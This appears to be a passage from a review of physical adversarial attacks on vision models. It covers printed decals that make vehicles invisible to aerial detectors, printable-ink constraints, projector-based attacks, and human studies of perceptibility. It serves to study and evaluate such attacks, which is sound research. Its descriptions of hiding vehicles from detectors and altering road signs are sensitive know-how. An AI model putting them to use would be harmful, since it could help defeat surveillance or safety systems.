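- Level 1 removes detail too fine for the camera to resolve from the air.
- Level 2 also discourages edges where the reference design, an ordinary cargo marking, has none.
- Level 3 also restricts the colours to the ink list.
- Level 4 also keeps the decal close to the reference design.

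The edge rule is a weighted form of total variation. If $\delta$ is the decal and $a$ the reference design, it averages

$$\|\nabla \delta\|\; e^{-\|\nabla a\|/0.1}$$

over the decal. An edge costs its full strength where the reference design is flat, but under 1% of that where the design has an edge of strength 0.5. The closeness rule charges nothing until a colour differs from the reference by more than a set CIEDE2000 budget.

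These penalties only guide the search. A projection enforces the constraints at every step by blurring the decal and replacing each colour with the nearest ink colour. The replacement gives no useful gradient, because a slight change in the requested colour usually leads to the same ink, so the program computes the gradient as if the replacement had not happened.

That shortcut once made the segmentation model UPerNet-Swin-T look immune. When the researchers attacked it directly, the decal fooled it 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the unoptimised marking. After they had the optimiser set a probability for each ink in each region and also changed the attack's objective, the rate rose to 5.9%.

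The full set of constraints makes the attack much less effective. For a decal 1.2 m wide, the success rate against another segmentation model, SegFormer-B0, fell from 4.2% at level 0 to 0.1% at level 4.

### Two decals that differ only in their inks

To isolate the effect of the printer's colours, Shrestha and colleagues computed pairs of 2 m decals at level 4. In each pair, one decal could use colours spaced evenly through the red, green and blue range, while the other could use only the measured inks. The two decals shared all seventeen other recorded settings. They computed each version three times from different random starts, then tested the decals in simulation on eleven models.

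A decal counts as successful if the model locates the vehicle without the decal but not with it. The table gives the average success rate of the three runs, alongside the rate for the cargo marking before optimisation. The first eight rows are segmentation models, which mark the pixels that belong to a vehicle. CLIPSeg does this for any object the user describes in words. The last four rows are detectors, which draw boxes around vehicles.

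| Model | Unoptimised marking | Evenly spaced colours | Measured inks | Do the runs overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 17.3% | 65.5% | 77.5% | no |
| SegFormer-B0 | 0.1% | 10.6% | 14.7% | no |
| SegFormer-B2 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | no |
| FCN-R50 | 1.2% | 18.7% | 21.3% | yes |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 1.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | yes |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 0.3% | 3.7% | 3.5% | yes |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 32.6% | 55.3% | 43.4% | no |
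| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 37.0% | 53.6% | 41.4% | no |
| YOLOv8n | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.4% | no |
| FCOS | 4.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% | no |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% | almost |
| RetinaNet | 3.4% | 5.4% | 5.1% | yes |

The measured inks helped the attack on three of the six ordinary segmentation models and hurt it on CLIPSeg and two detectors. The gains are surprising because a tighter constraint should either weaken an attack or leave it unchanged. They are also uneven. The gain on SegFormer-B2 is half a percentage point, and the largest is on DeepLabv3-R101, which had located only 27% of the vehicles to begin with. In a first run, the measured inks had helped on all six segmentation models, but the advantage held on only three after repeat runs.

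Shrestha and colleagues used further palettes on SegFormer-B0 to test whether duller or fewer colours explain the gain by steering the optimiser towards patterns that survive a distant photograph. The measured inks scored 15.1%. Palettes of eight much more vivid inks scored 14.6% and 14.2%, so dullness doesn't explain the gain. Palettes of 3, 5, 16 and 32 inks scored between 10.7% and 12.6%, with no consistent trend as the number of inks increased.

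Hue had the largest effect. Three palettes with the same number of inks and roughly the same lightness and vividness, but random hues, scored 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. Each palette was run only once, but repeated runs of one palette typically differ by about 2 points, so the lowest score is probably not due to chance. Which colours a printer offers therefore seems to matter more than how many it has or how vivid they are, though nobody has explained why.

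### What an ordinary decal does

The column for the unoptimised marking is a size-matched control. Sticking anything on a vehicle hides part of it and may confuse a model, so Shrestha and colleagues place the reference design on the same vehicles at the same size and subtract its success rate:

$$\text{net success} = \text{rate with the optimised decal} - \text{rate with the control}$$

For FCOS and the measured inks, the optimisation accounts for 0.7 of the raw 5.6 percentage points, and the rest comes from having a decal there. After subtracting the effect of having a decal, no detector had a rate above 2.6 points. Reporting only the raw figures would have overstated the optimisation's effect several times over.

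The decal's measured advantage also depends on the control. A plain grey square of the same size fooled SegFormer-B0 8.2% of the time, and the cargo marking 0.1%. The decal with measured inks therefore gains 14.6 points over the marking but 6.5 over the grey square. The marking is the right control for measuring how much the recolouring added, while the grey square is better for testing whether the pattern does more than cover the roof.

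Another weakness is that the 2,534 test cases show only three vehicles, a box truck and two pickups. The simulated city had ten vehicle models, and the optimisation used the other seven. Different views of the same vehicle are not independent evidence. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly drew three vehicles at random from these three, with replacement. One draw in nine picks the same vehicle three times, so a 95% interval can exclude zero only if the effect appears on each vehicle separately. An interval that includes zero is therefore weak evidence that a decal has no effect.

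### The printed decals

For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues printed the decal at model scale, put it on two die-cast vehicles and photographed them from above with and without it. A model vehicle close to the camera fills as much of the picture as a real one seen from the air, so each photograph corresponds to a flying height. That height fell within the simulated range in 21 of the 24 pairs, and RetinaNet located the vehicle in both photographs of all 21.

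If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of no success in 21 independent trials is $(1-p)^{21}$. That chance is 5% at $p = 0.133$, which the researchers report as the upper limit. The simulated rate for views from nearly overhead was 0.121, and at that rate 21 failures in a row would still happen about 7% of the time. The test found no transfer to print, but it can't rule out that the printed decal works as well as it did in simulation.

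Even this limit is optimistic, because the 21 pairs come from only seven camera poses. If photographs from the same pose always gave the same result, there would be only seven trials and the limit would be 0.35. One pair from below the simulated heights did succeed, which fits the simulations, where SegFormer-B0 failed far more often at low altitude. The researchers could not test SegFormer-B0 on the photographs, because it properly located the bare vehicle in only 5 of 24. There are therefore no printed results for the segmentation models, where the measured inks had helped.

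Woo and Lee's results only partly support Shrestha and colleagues, who cite them as agreeing. Woo and Lee put full-size printed patches on or around real cars and filmed them from about 40 and 60 m up. The roof patches clearly kept some effect in print, cutting the detector's confidence to 20–34% of its usual level in a side street and 21–75% in a car park.

In digital tests, strips laid around the car worked better than roof patches, lowering confidence by 85.5% compared with 72.6%. In print the strips did worse than the roof patches, leaving 43% and 75% of the confidence in two tests. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because a roof patch moves with the car, whereas strips on the ground are easily misaligned. However, they report no printed control. In their digital tests, a random roof patch lowered average precision from 56.2% to 20.0% and the optimised one lowered it to 6.0%, so almost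 three-quarters of the fall came from covering the roof.

### Angle and distance

A digital test can also be inaccurate for a printed patch because it gets the geometry wrong. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed patches to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and photographed each from about 300 viewpoints. They compared the results with predictions from two methods. One warps the patch and pastes it onto a picture of the object. The other, *AdvScene*, rebuilds the scene in 3D from photographs, attaches the patch to the object's surface and renders it from the same viewpoints.

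| Distance and angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | *AdvScene* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m, over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| All views | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The pasted patch greatly overestimates success close up and from the side, where the printed patch almost never worked. *AdvScene* is accurate there but overestimates success at long range, and its near-perfect overall figure is partly due to errors that cancel out. Angle alone doesn't explain the failures, since the printed patches worked best beyond 45 degrees at one to three metres.

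Yuan and Zhang then used the rebuilt scenes to test common techniques from physical attacks. Averaging over changes in position, angle and size greatly widened the range of views from which a patch worked. Neither the non-printability score nor an L2 penalty on the patch made much difference. The L2 result is encouraging because it suggests that limiting the change may barely weaken the patch. The non-printability result is less informative because the rebuilt scenes don't model printing defects or reflections. They can show that using printable colours barely weakens a patch, but not whether it helps after printing.

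### A bound on what the camera captures

A study from 2021 put the device's limits and the bound on appearance into the same optimisation. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, altered objects with patterned light from a digital projector, without touching them. They modelled the photograph at each pixel as

$$g = V\,M(f) + b$$

where $f$ is the colour sent to the projector, $M$ the device's brightness response, $V$ a matrix that describes how the surface mixes and absorbs colours, and $b$ the background light. The attack may change the photograph by at most $\alpha$, and every value of $f$ must stay between 0 and 1.

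If the attack's target is a photograph the device can't produce, the program computes the $f$ this would need, clips it to the valid range and recomputes the photograph. For example, in a single colour channel with $g = 0.5f + 0.2$, a target of 0.8 would need $f = 1.2$, which the program clips to 1, giving 0.7. With three channels that mix, clipping gives a photograph the device can produce, but not always the one nearest the target.

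The attack succeeded in 31 of 64 attempts: 16 out of 16 on a cardigan, 8 on a basketball, 4 on a coffee mug and 3 on a teddy bear. Light can change the photograph only a little when the surface is shiny or strongly coloured. In a separate comparison on a book, the method succeeded with 10 of 15 target labels, against 3 for an earlier method that corrected colours uniformly across the picture.

Gnanasambandam and colleagues conclude that a projected-light attack cannot go unnoticed, because a pattern strong enough to overcome the losses in the optics remains visible. They measure that visibility sensibly, by comparing photographs of the object under patterned light and under plain light from the same projector. The projector's own effect is present in both photographs and largely cancels out.

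### Comparing a print with a print

Researchers who print their objects could do the same, and should, because printing can change colors enough for people to notice. The dental study *Masking Ability of Monolithic and Layered Zirconia Crowns on Discolored Substrates* quotes an international standard under which half of viewers notice a CIEDE2000 difference of 0.8 and half still accept one of 1.8. *Perceptibility and Acceptability Thresholds for Color Differences in Ceramic Shade Tabs*, also a dental study, found that dentists and patients needed a difference of about 2.3 to notice it. The printing industry's usual tolerance is looser, corresponding to 3.3 on average, according to *A Discussion on Printing Color Difference Tolerance by CIEDE2000 Color Difference Formula*.

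Observers who compare prints side by side can be stricter than that. In *Acceptable Color Differences for Printed Color Samples* (Huang, Shang and colleagues, 2025), observers rejected pairs half the time when the two colors differed by roughly one to two CIELAB units.

The median error of 14.4 on Shrestha and colleagues' chart is 18 times the lowest of these thresholds and more than four times the industry's tolerance. These multiples are rough, because CIEDE2000 is meant for small differences and the chart includes many vivid colours that a plain mug would never need. He, Xiao and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Optimizing Parametric Factors in CIELAB and CIEDE2000 Color-Difference Formulas* that the formulas come from flat samples and that no standard covers solid objects. Still, an attacker who limits the colour change in the file to 2 can't guarantee that the print will be within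 2 of the file.

Suppose the original colour is (60, 40, 20) in CIELAB and the attack makes it (60, 42, 21), a difference of 2.2. The printer turns the first into (55, 28, 14) and the second into (55, 29, 15).

| Comparison | CIELAB difference |
|---|---|
| Altered file with original file | 2.2 |
| Altered print with original file | 13.1 |
| Original print with original file | 14.3 |
| Altered print with original print | 1.4 |

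The altered print differs greatly from the file, but the unaltered print differs even more. Only the last row isolates the attack's effect on the physical object people will handle. A print of the altered object should therefore be compared with a print of the unaltered one, made on the same printer and material and photographed in the same light. Printing the unaltered design twice would also show how much two copies differ without an attack, and a change smaller than that can't count as visible evidence of one.

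Shrestha and colleagues had the same problem during optimisation. The original cargo marking broke the constraint because it contained colours missing from the ink list, so they had to add them. Their physical test compared a vehicle carrying the decal with a bare one, which shows whether the decal fools a detector but not how far it departs from an ordinary marking.

A sticker for a metal road sign needs a second comparison, between a plain printed copy and the real sign, because drivers are used to the real sign. If the plain copy already looks wrong, drivers may notice the sticker however small the attack's change is.

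## Whether people still recognise the object

Comparing measurements of the original and altered prints can show how much an attack changed a mug, but whether the result is still a mug depends on what people call it. Researchers have asked viewers what the object is (recognisability), whether someone has altered it (noticeability) and whether it looks natural (naturalness).

A distance formula can replace these questions only if people would give the same answer about every object within the bound. The useful experiments therefore test whether people's answers differ between objects at the same distance from the original.

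### Naming the object

Xiao and colleagues tested whether 49 people could recognise the objects they had altered from rendered pictures. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each picture appeared for two seconds, and the participant then had unlimited time to choose between the object's true class and the class the attacker had aimed for. Five people judged each picture, and 99.29% of the 3,820 answers were correct. The researchers report a limit of 50 trials per person, but that would allow at most 2,450 answers, so the limit probably applied to each session.

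Offering only these two options is reasonable because the attack pushes the object towards one particular class, which would be the most likely wrong answer if the object confused people at all. A forced choice can also reveal a slight bias towards the target that would not show if people could name the object freely. Random guessing gives 50%, so careless participants lower the score and weaken support for the researchers' claim. A score above 99% is therefore strong evidence that the objects did not look like their targets.

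This is weaker evidence that people could have named the objects without being given options. If an attack reduced a chair to a lump with four stubs, nearly everyone would still choose "chair" over "aeroplane", but without those options some might say "table" and others might not name anything. Each picture also showed the object from only one angle.

The test also can't show whether the changes were noticeable, because a chair covered in visible dents would probably have scored just as well. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless conclude from it that the changes were subtle. Athalye and colleagues reported no viewer test, so their claim that their objects remained identifiable has even less support.

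People's answers depend on the wording of the question as well as the options. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate which label a machine will give to an adversarial image, including images of 3D objects. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this kind of agreement between people and machines to educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour, and on the short list of answers offered. When those factors were controlled, agreement fell almost to chance. Neither result implies that people misrecognise the object, since someone might guess that a machine would label the patterned turtle a rifle and still see a turtle.

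### Noticing the change

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how visible different attacks are by collecting about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 pairs of photographs, each pair made up of an original and an altered version. Participants saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the other picture for a second, then said whether the two were the same or different. The study covered seven kinds of attack at three bounds each. The table gives the share of pairs that people called different for the five attacks that don't use LPIPS.

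| Attack | Small bound | Medium bound | Large bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ noise (2, 4 and 8 out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 noise | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to JPEG data | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Slightly shifted pixels | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |

People reported a difference in 4.1% of identical pairs. If they made false alarms at the same rate on altered pairs, they actually saw about 7% of the L∞ changes at 4/255 and 36% at 8/255. Recolouring, the change most like repainting an object, was the easiest to notice at every bound.

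These rates depend heavily on the task. The rate at 4/255 was above half in the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training*, compared with 11% here. The images and the networks under attack also differed, so the task may not explain the whole gap. Still, it is harder to spot a difference with a second to look and a blank screen in between than with two mugs side by side on a table, so changes within a bound that people miss in the brief test could be noticeable when they compare the objects directly.

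Laidlaw and colleagues then compared the answers with several distance formulas. LPIPS computed with AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with the share of changes people noticed. Even LPIPS with an untrained network did better than the L2 distance between pixels.

This is the best support for a perceptual bound, but it compares averages. Each of the 21 combinations of attack and bound contributes one mean distance and one percentage, and averaging removes differences in how visible the changes are from one picture to another. The result therefore shows that LPIPS can rank batches of altered pictures by visibility, but not that two pictures with the same LPIPS distance are equally hard to tell from their originals, which a bound on a single object requires.

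An earlier behavioural study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), compared several distance measures with people's judgements of when two images become just noticeably different. Pixel norms, SSIM and distances between a network's activations all failed to match these judgements. The pixel 3-norm, which adds up the cubes of the changes and takes the cube root, came closest but still left a lot of variation.

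### Two changes of the same size

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a norm bound preserves what people see. They showed 399 participants small images and asked them to choose one of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images altered to mislead people as well as the network. Both kinds of altered image were about the same distance from the originals.

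The digit experiment used the L0 norm, which counts the changed pixels. An ordinary attack changed 4.9% of the pixels on average. For the third group, a member of the team edited the digits by hand in a photo editor, changing 4.5% of the pixels, or about 35 out of 784. In the two experiments with photographs, the researchers measured resemblance with the SSIM score, keeping it high for ordinary attacks and low for those meant to mislead people. The table gives the share of correct answers.

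| Images and distance | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, L0 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Photographs, L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Photographs, L∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digits show both ways a bound can fail. Changing one pixel in twenty left the digit as readable as before when the changes were scattered over the image, but slightly fewer changes turned it into another digit when they were arranged as a stroke. A limit on a patch's area has the same weakness on a road sign, since two short strips of black tape can turn a 3 into an 8. A driver would then read a 30 sign as 80, and a model that did the same would be reading the sign as people do.

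The photographs are weaker evidence against the bounds that attackers use, because the images were only 32 pixels wide and the changes allowed were larger. An L∞ distance of 0.1 is about 26/255, three times the commonly used 8/255. An L2 distance of 6, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 28/255, more than four times the change that Laidlaw and colleagues' largest L2 bound allows. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower thresholds might make it impossible to fool people, though such thresholds might also stop the attack from working.

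They also show that replacing the norm with SSIM doesn't solve the problem. A portrait in which the faces of Judi Dench and Daniel Craig were swapped had an SSIM of 0.95 with the original, while adding random noise to the portrait gave 0.87. A slightly rotated and shifted picture of a horse scored only 0.36, although the horse was still easy to recognise.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) turns this kind of failure into an attack. Its invariance-based adversarial examples change people's answer but not the model's. The attack searches for an image of a different class that is as close as possible to the original, after small shifts and rotations, and then moves the original towards it within the bound. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5.

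They made 100 such digits for each bound and counted a success when more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new label. With an L∞ bound of 0.3, the automatic attack succeeded 21% of the time and changes made by hand succeeded 26% of the time. With a bound of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. One network was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change within 0.4. It agreed with people on only 12% of the digits changed by hand, because the guarantee still held when the change had turned the image into a different digit.

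A bound of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual 8/255 for photographs, and it lets an attacker raise a black background to 40% brightness and lower a white stroke to 60%. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because they were the only images on which anyone had trained networks to withstand such large changes. The experiment shows what can go wrong when a bound is too loose, but it doesn't imply that 8/255 is too loose for photographs.

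Their theoretical result applies to any distance, including LPIPS and curvature. They call a distance aligned with human judgement if

$$d(x, x_1) < d(x, x_2)$$

whenever $x$ and $x_1$ belong to the same class and $x_2$ belongs to another. Anyone who had such a distance could classify everything perfectly. They would keep one labelled example of each class and give every new picture the label of its nearest example. Finding an aligned distance is therefore as hard as building a recogniser that always agrees with people.

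Safe bounds are still possible. A bound is safe if it is smaller than the smallest change that alters the class, even if it also forbids many harmless changes. For example, it could rule out an even coat of green paint on a mug because an equally large change, arranged differently, would make the mug look like something else. Attackers who find such a bound too strict will loosen it, and then they need evidence from viewers that people still recognise the object.

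Changes at more usual sizes can also affect people. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that subtle changes to photographs influence human judgements as well as those of networks. A viewer influenced in this way may lean slightly towards "clock" in a forced choice and still call the picture an elephant. To change the category people saw outright, Gaziv and colleagues needed gradients from networks trained to resist attacks, so an attacker who targets such a network has more reason to check the finished object with people.

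### Judging without the original

The third question is whether an object looks natural on its own. Attacks that recolour a picture or redraw it with a generative model rely on the result looking natural, because they don't limit its pixel distance from the original.

Whether people still recognise the object can vary widely for one method. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) introduced cAdv, which recolours regions of a photograph with a colourisation network. In its human test, people saw an altered and an unaltered picture together for three seconds and were asked which was realistic. They chose the altered one 47.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference.

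In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) retested cAdv and five other attacks. They invited 599 people and excluded those who dropped out or failed tests of colour vision, comprehension or attention, which left 346. Each participant rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 altered ones, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The attack success rate in the table is the share of photographs for which the attack fooled the network.

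| Attack | What it does | Attack success | Altered photos | Real photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | shifts hue and saturation | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | recolours regions with a network | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | recolours regions from a set of realistic colours | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | edits with a generative model | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | edits with a generative model | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
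| ACA | redraws with a generative model | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

An attack counted as imperceptible only if its average rating was within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs. The researchers used an equivalence test, which assumes that the gap is larger than 0.2 unless the data rule that out. An ordinary significance test would have been misleading because a small or careless study can fail to find a real difference. None of the six attacks met the threshold. The most natural-looking, AdvPP, had a gap of 1.1 points and seldom fooled the network.

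Carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason for the two cAdv results. Careless answers do push a two-way choice towards 50%, the result an attacker hopes for, whereas they count against the attacker in the recognition test of Xiao and colleagues. But if attentive viewers had spotted every altered picture, 95% of the answers would have had to be random guesses to produce 47.6%.

The network under attack probably matters more. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a network trained to withstand small changes, which they suggest may have forced more obvious alterations. If so, cAdv's changes could be easy to notice in attacks on such a network even if they are hard to spot in attacks on an ordinary one. Printed objects also need larger changes, so a naturalness score from an easy digital attack may not apply to the printed version.

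Their participants also knew that some pictures had been modified and had read a short explanation of how. A pedestrian passing a repainted car has no such warning, so the ratings probably overstate how often unsuspecting people would notice the changes. The ratings are a fairer test of researchers' earlier claim that the changes in attacks like these are imperceptible.

Automatic measures were poor substitutes for people's ratings. A combined score from eight of them ranked NCF first, although people found its pictures the least realistic. Of 15 measures compared with people's ratings of individual pictures, a learned quality score called TOPIQ matched them best, but its rank correlation within an attack was rarely above 0.3 and was close to zero for three attacks. The multimodal model GPT-4o did better on obvious recolourings but marked only 29% of AdvPP's pictures as altered.

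### Whether an image generator can judge naturalness

A more recent approach uses image generators. Many of them learn to recover pictures from added noise, and their errors tend to be smaller on pictures that fit the patterns they have learned. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, tested whether those errors match what people find natural. If $L(x)$ is a generator's average error on picture $x$ and $R(x)$ is the average human rating from 1 to 5, the study compares

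$$L(x') - L(x) \qquad\text{with}\qquad R(x) - R(x')$$

Both differences should be large when the altered picture $x'$ looks much less natural than the original.

The altered pictures contained almost the same material as the originals, but rearranged. In 140 photographs of faces, shown both upright and upside down, the eyes and mouth were flipped in place. In 288 computer-generated scenes, either the floor's shadows or reflections were mirrored, or the central object was mirrored so that its shading no longer matched the lighting. After screening, the sample consisted of 143 people who rated the faces and 105 who rated the scenes.

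Across 25 image and video generators, the median correlation with people was 0.75 for faces and 0.33 for scenes, and the best generators reached 0.84 and 0.64. Five standard formulas for comparing pictures, including SSIM and LPIPS, had medians of only 0.10 for faces and 0.25 for scenes. The generators also shared some of people's perceptual weaknesses, such as being much less sensitive to a flipped mouth when the whole face was upside down.

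This is promising for comparing two versions of one object. An attacker or a tester could render a mug with and without an altered texture and see how much the generator's error rises. It is less useful when no original exists, which is the case plausibility is meant to cover. The error on a single picture had almost no relation to people's ratings, with median correlations between −0.20 and 0.24, because it depends mostly on how complicated the scene is. Removing a shadow could lower the error while making the scene physically wrong.

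The generators were also only weakly sensitive to reflections whose hue didn't match the object, which people strongly disliked. This is a serious flaw in a naturalness measure for physical attacks, because most of them work through colour. Fukiage also didn't optimise any picture to fool the generators. An attacker who used the generator's error as a penalty would be searching for pictures that the generator wrongly scores as natural, and Ghildyal and Liu have shown that such a search can easily mislead LPIPS.

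### When only the model still recognises the object

Some researchers check recognisability with a second network instead of people, as Tu and colleagues did with the objects they reshaped for car roofs. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) shows why such a check can be wrong.

This attack reverses the usual conditions. It requires a change larger than some minimum and a model that still gives the right answer:

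$$\|x' - x\|_2 > \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x') = y$$

The program takes gradient steps that keep the model confident in the correct label. Whenever the picture gets closer than $\varepsilon$ to the original, the program projects it back out to that distance.

Five people then labelled small photographs altered in this way, and could answer "cannot tell". The table compares their results with those of a second network that was not used in the attack. The last column gives people's accuracy on pictures with random noise of the same L2 norm.

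| L2 distance | Attacked model | Second network | People | People, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 93% | 85% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 97% | 88% | 81% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 64% | 37% | 44% |
| 16 | 100% | 49% | 8% | 5% |

At the largest distance, people answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time, while the attacked model remained fully confident. The second network, used as a stand-in for people, still classified nearly half the pictures correctly, so a researcher who relied on it would have greatly overestimated how well people could recognise them.

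The study collected only 260 judgements. The 8% figure comes from just 12 of them, and its 95% interval runs up to 25%. That is enough to distinguish people from a model at 100%, but it can't show whether people recognise the object more or less easily under the structured change than under random noise. Borji treats the study as a pilot and has released the materials for a larger one.

These pictures are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the model labels them correctly. They matter for physical objects because they show that a network's label can't stand in for human judgement. If a reshaped couch hides a car from one detector while another network still labels it a couch, people may or may not agree with that label, and the only way to find out is to ask them.

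### From pictures to objects

All of these studies showed people images. Someone holding a printed mug can see it in three dimensions, turn it towards the light and feel ripples in its surface. They will probably name it more easily than someone shown a rendering for two seconds, and they will probably also notice the alteration sooner. A driver passing a sign in the rain has less information than a participant at a desk. Scores from screens could therefore be too high or too low for a printed object, depending on the conditions in which people see it.

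A test with printed objects could use the three questions in an order that doesn't give the answers away. Participants would first name the object in their own words, before anyone mentioned an alteration, and then say whether anything about it looked odd. Finally, they would see an unaltered print and say whether the two differed. A separate group would answer the first two questions about the unaltered print, since some people may call an ordinary printed mug a cup or find its plastic surface strange.

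Such a test would need only a few people to detect a serious loss of recognition. If 100 people each named the altered object correctly, a true error rate above 3% would be unlikely, because at that rate all 100 would be right less than 5% of the time. Measuring whether people notice the alteration or find the object natural takes more answers, because those rates are further from zero and need to be compared with the rates for the unaltered print. For images, Fazlija and colleagues estimate that testing one attack with 50 eligible participants costs about £215, including payments to people who fail the checks.
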